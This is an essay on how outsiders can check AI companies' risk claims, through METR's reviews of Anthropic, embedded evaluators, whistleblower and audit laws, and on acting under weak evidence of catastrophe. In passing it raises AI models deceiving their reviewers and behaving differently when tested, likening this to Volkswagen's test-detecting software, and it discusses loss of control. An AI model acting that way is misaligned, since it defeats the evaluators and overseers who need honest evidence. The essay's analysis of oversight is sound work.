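The best sign of a reviewer's independence is public disagreement. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that the risk from AI automating its research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised the company's use of staff surveys and objected that AI might speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it. By November, METR had found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled while AI still worked mostly as an assistant, which confirmed the objection.

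Anthropic also tried a quicker kind of review, giving Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asking it whether the August risk report misrepresented or omitted anything. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It described one section as "more reassuring than the full record", and Anthropic published the criticism. An AI reviewer can read far more than a visitor can, but Anthropic trained this one and chose what to show it. If the worry is that Claude might deceive people, Claude's opinion of the report is especially poor evidence.

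In September 2026 Dario Amodei went further and promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with access like an employee's. Such evaluators would see decisions as the company made them instead of reconstructing them from files, and METR's changing view of the bottlenecks shows how misleading the first few weeks can be. But they might also befriend the staff and come to share their assumptions. Amodei named METR as a suitable organisation, but McCandlish wrote that the work behind METR's November report had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it. He still described the embedded evaluators as part of a commitment.

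METR (2025) helped to write a standard called AEF-1, which sets out what independence, access and openness an outside evaluation should have. When a company announces that independent experts have examined its model, readers can use such a standard to ask whether the experts could choose their own questions and publish the answers.

### What the law can add

All these arrangements depend on the company's consent, but governments can sometimes act without it. After METR's November report, the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi agreed that its members should read the full version. A confidential briefing has fewer risks than publication, and officials can question the people who collected the evidence. But the public then has to trust the officials. American intelligence agencies and politicians saw the secret evidence on Iraq's weapons and still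 misjudged it, so a briefing works best if the officials bring specialists who are free to disagree.

Employees can reveal what companies conceal, but they may be punished for it. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and training a dangerous model may be legal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. It forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so a researcher like Jacob Coxon, who trained models, might not qualify. It also does not protect someone who posts a warning on X instead of taking it to an official.

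An official report of a warning like Coxon's could still be more useful than a post, because an investigator could interview the senior people whose private remarks he described and ask what evidence they had. Some companies also have their own policies for such reports. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, asks about these policies in a survey and planned to publish the answers so that employees and journalists could hold companies to them.

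Illinois has gone beyond voluntary reviews with Senate Bill 315, which makes outside audits a legal duty, so a company can't cancel the audit in the year when it has most to hide. But a legal duty doesn't guarantee a good auditor. Publicly traded American companies have had to submit audited accounts since the 1930s, yet Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000. An AI auditor who hopes for consulting contracts would have the same conflict of interest, and AI has no agreed rules, like those in accounting, for checking a claim of safety.

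### What outside checks leave open

McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which cheated in emissions tests of its diesel cars. Software in the cars detected the official test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during it. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. They didn't need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone can hire a car, but outsiders do need the developer's permission to test an unreleased AI model. METR lists 22 assessments of AI risk, of which 19 were partnerships. The other three examined models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which release models that anybody can download.

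A reviewer who needs a company's permission to see its evidence may become cautious about criticising it. Suppose she would endorse 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. She would then be 4.5 times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. If fear of losing access led her to endorse 60% of false claims, that ratio would fall to 1.5, and her review would add little to the company's own word. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is evidence that it hasn't become this cautious, though outsiders can't see which disagreements it chose not to press. They would have less reason to worry if several evaluators had access and a company couldn't dismiss one for an unwelcome result.

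Some evidence would be dangerous to publish whoever collected it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a company leave out such details but give them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in its report. The statement should at least confirm that the missing material supports the conclusion. It could also separate cuts made for safety from those made for commercial reasons. McCandlish gave both reasons for the cuts in METR's report, and a reader can't tell which applied to a particular passage.

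Even with full access, the investigators could not have verified a path to extinction. METR's November finding confirms an intermediate prediction of the argument for extinction and should worry anyone who thought that step unlikely. But nobody has built a superintelligence, so the investigators could not examine whether one would want people dead or could reach the last survivors.

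## What to do while the evidence is weak

No inspection can settle whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, so governments must decide whether to act before anyone knows. People often confuse how probable the catastrophe is with how probable it must be to justify a particular measure. The required probability depends on the measure. A 10% chance of engine failure is enough to ground an aircraft, while the same chance of rain is not enough to cancel a wedding.

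### A small chance of an enormous loss

The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. By this standard, a safety measure is worth its cost if

chance of disaster × share of that chance the measure removes × size of the loss > cost of the measure

The case for acting on weak evidence is that precautions can be worthwhile even when the risk is low. If a government values each life at $1 million, well below the figures that rich countries use, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. An inspection scheme that costs $1 billion and cuts the risk by a thousandth is then worthwhile if the risk is above 1 in 8,000. A worldwide slowdown that costs $5 trillion and cuts the risk by a tenth is worthwhile if the risk is above 1 in 160.

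The thresholds depend heavily on how well the measure works. If rivals ignored the slowdown and it removed only 1/200 of the risk, the probability of disaster would have to be above 12.5% to justify it. If the slowdown increased the risk, it would not be justified at any probability. People who agree about the size of the risk can therefore disagree about a slowdown if they expect it to have different effects.

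*Big bang, low bar* compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who feared that its rubber seals would fail in the cold. The engineers had no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. When people have to choose, doing nothing is one of the options, and they must compare it with the others using whatever rough estimates they have.

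### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough loss can justify almost any precaution, anyone can demand anything by naming a large enough loss. Bostrom (2009) makes this objection in *Pascal's mugging*, a short dialogue. A mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him tomorrow by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the man has such powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet contains 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, so the expected return is 100 happy days in exchange for one, and Pascal hands over the wallet. If Pascal had named a smaller probability, the mugger could have promised more days.

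According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in 2007 and imagined a mugger who threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. The argument doesn't need magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and relies on plausible claims about humanity's long future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it.

One reply is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in a million. This blocks the mugger's argument, but small risks add up. If a thousand factories each have a one-in-two-million chance of poisoning the same river, every owner can ignore the risk, although the chance that the river is poisoned is about 1 in 2,000. People also vote in elections that a single vote is very unlikely to decide, and hardly anyone thinks they are wrong to do so.

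Another reply is to believe a claim less as its stakes grow. Pascal does this at first in the dialogue. He gives the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of repaying 100 livres but a much lower chance of repaying 20,000, because he doubts the man has that much. If his confidence falls in proportion to the size of the promise, to 1 in 200,000, the expected repayment is a tenth of a livre in both cases and he should keep his wallet. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that the mugger never objects to this reasoning.

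The economist Robin Hanson proposed a stricter version, known as the leverage penalty. If the fate of a billion people depends on one person's choice, only one person in a billion can be the one who chooses, so a claim to be that person should start with very low odds of being true. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might lead people to dismiss such claims even when they are probable enough to act on. A few people do sometimes hold such a position, as the physicists who tested the first atomic bomb would have if the atmosphere could have caught fire.

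Neither reply applies directly to someone like Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction above 10%. No sensible cut-off would exclude 10%, since a person who ignored a risk of that size would play Russian roulette with a ten-chamber revolver. Hubinger also didn't raise the stakes to overcome a refusal. The number of people alive fixes the stakes, and he gave his estimate with them in mind. *Big bang, low bar* similarly dismisses the mugging objection because the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny.

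That answer isn't quite enough, because a speaker can claim a high probability as easily as high stakes, and the listener still has to decide how far to believe him. If she puts the probability at 1%, she has an ordinary decision about a serious risk. She is in Pascal's position if she puts it at one in a billion and someone tells her to act anyway because trillions of future people are at stake.

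### When the reassuring argument is wrong

People who arrive at one in a billion usually rely on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters. A safety report gives the risk on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. The full risk is

(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

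Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw therefore contributes one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million, to the overall risk, while the possibility that the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. It would hardly change if the report's figure had been one in a trillion, or even zero.

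The chance that an argument is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. An argument can also fail because its model leaves something out, as happened at Castle Bravo, or because the underlying theory is incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay was heating it.

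Their main case is particle colliders. Some people feared that a collision might create a black hole, or a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island, a 1999 analysis put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year. If each of the roughly 30 steps in that analysis had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be about 0.3%.

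The safety case did contain a gap. In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the case had ignored the observer selection effect, which makes the Earth's survival poor evidence of safety. They corrected the argument and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the reassurance was justified despite the faulty reasoning. Many flaws similarly leave the conclusion intact, and the probability of disaster when a safety argument is flawed could be far lower than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues admit that this probability is the hardest number to estimate.

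The safety study for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva dealt with possible errors better, by using three arguments, each covering the failure of the one before. Established theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate. If they are wrong about that, it would probably keep an electric charge, and the evidence from cosmic rays would then apply to it. If that argument also fails, either the black hole would grow too slowly to matter or others like it would already have consumed dense stars that astronomers can see. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the study, mentioned probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk. Using three arguments makes the conclusion much safer, but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. The collider started in September 2008 and has harmed no one, as people would expect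 whether the risk was one in a million or one in a trillion.

Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the estimate in the example rises from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

### The same correction for alarming arguments

The formula can lower a high estimate as well as raise a low one. Suppose an argument implies a 99% risk of extinction, but has a 50% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 2% if it is flawed. The total risk is 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 2%, or about 50%. Long arguments about machines nobody has built deserve more doubt than published physics, so the correction to Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate should be large.

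The chance that an argument is flawed has less effect on moderate estimates of risk than on very small ones. Ord and colleagues say it might change a risk of about 10% to 10.001%, but only if the argument is almost certainly sound. A listener might instead think that an argument for 10% has a 90% chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 0.1% if it is. Her estimate is then 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 1.1%. Severe doubt has reduced the estimate by a factor of about nine, whereas slight doubt raised the reassuring estimate a thousandfold. To lower 10% to one in a million, she would have to be almost certain that the alarming argument fails and that no other argument for danger succeeds.

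She should also ask what the 10% already includes. If Hubinger thinks the argument is probably wrong and lowered his figure to allow for that, reducing it again for the same reason would count the doubt twice. Sceptics need to allow for doubt too. Someone may be 95% sure that software cannot want anything and that the risk is therefore zero. If the risk would be 2% were he wrong, his own beliefs imply an overall risk of 0.1%.

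### What false alarms cost

A government that acts on a 1% risk will usually find that there was nothing to fear. It loses the money it spent, and people may pay less attention to its next warning.

Tornadoes provide some of the best evidence on the effects of false alarms, because about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, controlling for other differences. A tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much places typically differ). False alarms affected casualties about as much as the length of advance warning did. Forecasters therefore could not save lives simply by issuing more warnings and accepting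 more false alarms.

In a laboratory test, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked people to decide whether to salt a town's roads. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. On each of 60 nights, 354 students at the University of Washington saw a forecast and chose whether to spend $1,000 of imaginary money on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the roads froze. The best policy was to salt whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer gave most of them advice, but different groups received it at different thresholds:

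| Computer advised salt at a frost chance of | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Frosts it missed | Average trust, 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 |

Trust rose a little as false alarms became rarer, but people made worse decisions at the 10% threshold. At 40%, people given the advice were no longer more likely to do what it recommended than people without it. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no reliable difference. Telling people the chance of frost along with the advice helped more. At the 20% threshold, this cut the average expected cost of a decision from about $1,050 to $991 and made people more likely to follow the advice.

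Even the best threshold for salting gave false alarms on 29 of 45 nights, because a missed frost cost five times as much as the salt. When the loss is much greater than the cost of protection, sound advice will be wrong most of the time, so a long list of predicted disasters that didn't happen is weak evidence that the precautions were foolish.

The damage to trust may also be smaller than Simmons and Sutter's figures suggest. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. Residents' beliefs about how often warnings were false did not match the actual false-alarm rates in their counties, and the actual rates did not predict whether residents said they had taken shelter. Simmons and Sutter used deaths, which are harder to misreport than behaviour, but places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways they could not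 measure.

Warnings about AI are too few and too vague to calculate a similar rate, and they ask for political change rather than an hour of sheltering in a cellar. Still, if 2027 ends without a loss of control, people will remember Jacob Coxon's remark that things could be out of control by then. The salt experiment suggests that a useful warning includes both a probability and a recommended action. Coxon gave only the recommendation, and Hubinger gave only the probability.

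### Precaution

The precautionary principle is, roughly, that people should avoid creating a risk of harm until they have clear evidence of safety. Its weak form appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong form requires anyone who wants to do something risky to prove that it is safe.

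The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle but argues that the strong form forbids every course of action, including inaction. A country that bans nuclear power to avoid accidents will probably burn more coal. A regulator that delays a drug to protect patients from side effects leaves other patients untreated. The expense of regulation can also lead to deaths, because it makes people poorer and poorer people tend to be less healthy. An American proposal to reduce arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives or more than a hundred. On one disputed estimate, every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one death, so the rule might have caused nearly 30 deaths. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to offer guidance only because people look at one risk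 and overlook the others.

Sunstein's criticism applies to a strict ban on advanced AI, which could delay medical discoveries or give a less careful country the lead. But a regulator still has reason to give extinction extra weight, because a delayed medicine can arrive later, whereas nobody can correct a mistake that causes extinction. Sunstein allows for a revised principle under which regulators pay careful attention to unlikely catastrophes and weigh them against the risks of preventing them. They would then have to estimate how well each measure works rather than choose whatever sounds safest.

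### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather prepare society to withstand shocks than restrict AI because of one theory about it. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks and make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself. Narayanan's slides on the essay list a free press, fair labour markets, training for workers and better public understanding of AI. Such measures would be useful whichever view of superintelligence is right. So would fixing software flaws and detecting epidemics early, since criminals and natural diseases already exist.

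Resilience could matter a great deal if people can recover from an AI catastrophe. In the earlier example based on Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, the more worried person put the total risk of a permanent disaster at 12%. If preparation raised the chance of recovering from a catastrophe from 50% to 80%, his estimate would fall to 6%. Strong public institutions might also reduce the risk of a permanent disaster that happens without a catastrophe, by making it harder for people to hand over control bit by bit. But better training for workers would do little against a system that could defeat every government.

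Narayanan also opposes nonproliferation, meaning efforts to keep powerful AI in few hands, because he thinks it concentrates power and makes shocks more sudden. This objection is stronger against permanent restrictions than short ones. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, selected organisations gained time to repair their software, which is a form of resilience.

### Promises that depend on evidence

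A government or company can also promise to take a costly step if a particular piece of evidence appears. Suppose an official thinks a slowdown is justified only if the risk is above 5%, and she now puts it at 1%. Her odds would have to rise from 1:99 to 1:19, so she needs evidence that is at least 5.2 times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it isn't. A test result that would appear 40% of the time if the danger is real and 2% of the time if it isn't is 20 times as likely, and would raise her estimate to 17%. She can announce in advance that she will support a slowdown if that result appears.

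A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% would raise it to only 2% after the same result, so the result wouldn't persuade him. He may still accept the promise to slow down as a compromise, because he sees only about a one-in-fifty chance of having to keep it. A worried colleague gets a commitment to act on the evidence she expects, so the two can agree on the promise while still disagreeing about the danger.

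Such promises need precise wording, because a company can meet a threshold on one reading and miss it on another, as Anthropic's two statements about its threshold for faster AI progress showed. An outside evaluator could decide such cases with less conflict of interest. The evidence must also arrive early enough to act on. If a flood barrier takes six hours to close, the town has to start closing it at least six hours before the water arrives. Similarly, a slowdown that needs an international agreement may take years to arrange.

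### Matching the measure to the evidence

Weak evidence can justify measures that are cheap, useful for other reasons or easy to reverse. Expensive measures need stronger evidence, especially if people could not undo them:

| Measure | Cost if the danger is unreal | Can people undo it? | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, access for outside evaluators | small | yes | a plausible mechanism |
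| Software repairs, disease detection, stronger institutions | moderate, with other benefits | mostly | ordinary evidence of fraud, hacking or disease |
| Outside tests and a waiting period before a model helps build its successors | some delay | yes | real incidents, or models that behave differently when tested |
| A temporary halt to improving the most capable models | large | partly, since a lost lead may be hard to regain | a result named in advance, confirmed by outsiders, and good reason to expect rivals to comply |
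| A permanent worldwide ban with powers to enforce it | very large | hardly, since governments seldom give up such powers | strong evidence that control would fail and that milder measures would not work |

Developers should meet the same standard, because building a superintelligence could be the least reversible step of all. Suppose a laboratory has an argument that its next system is safe, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and a 10% risk of extinction if it is. The total risk is 1 in 10,000, or 800,000 expected deaths. To lower that risk, the laboratory would need other arguments that hold even if the first one fails, as the physicists had for their collider.
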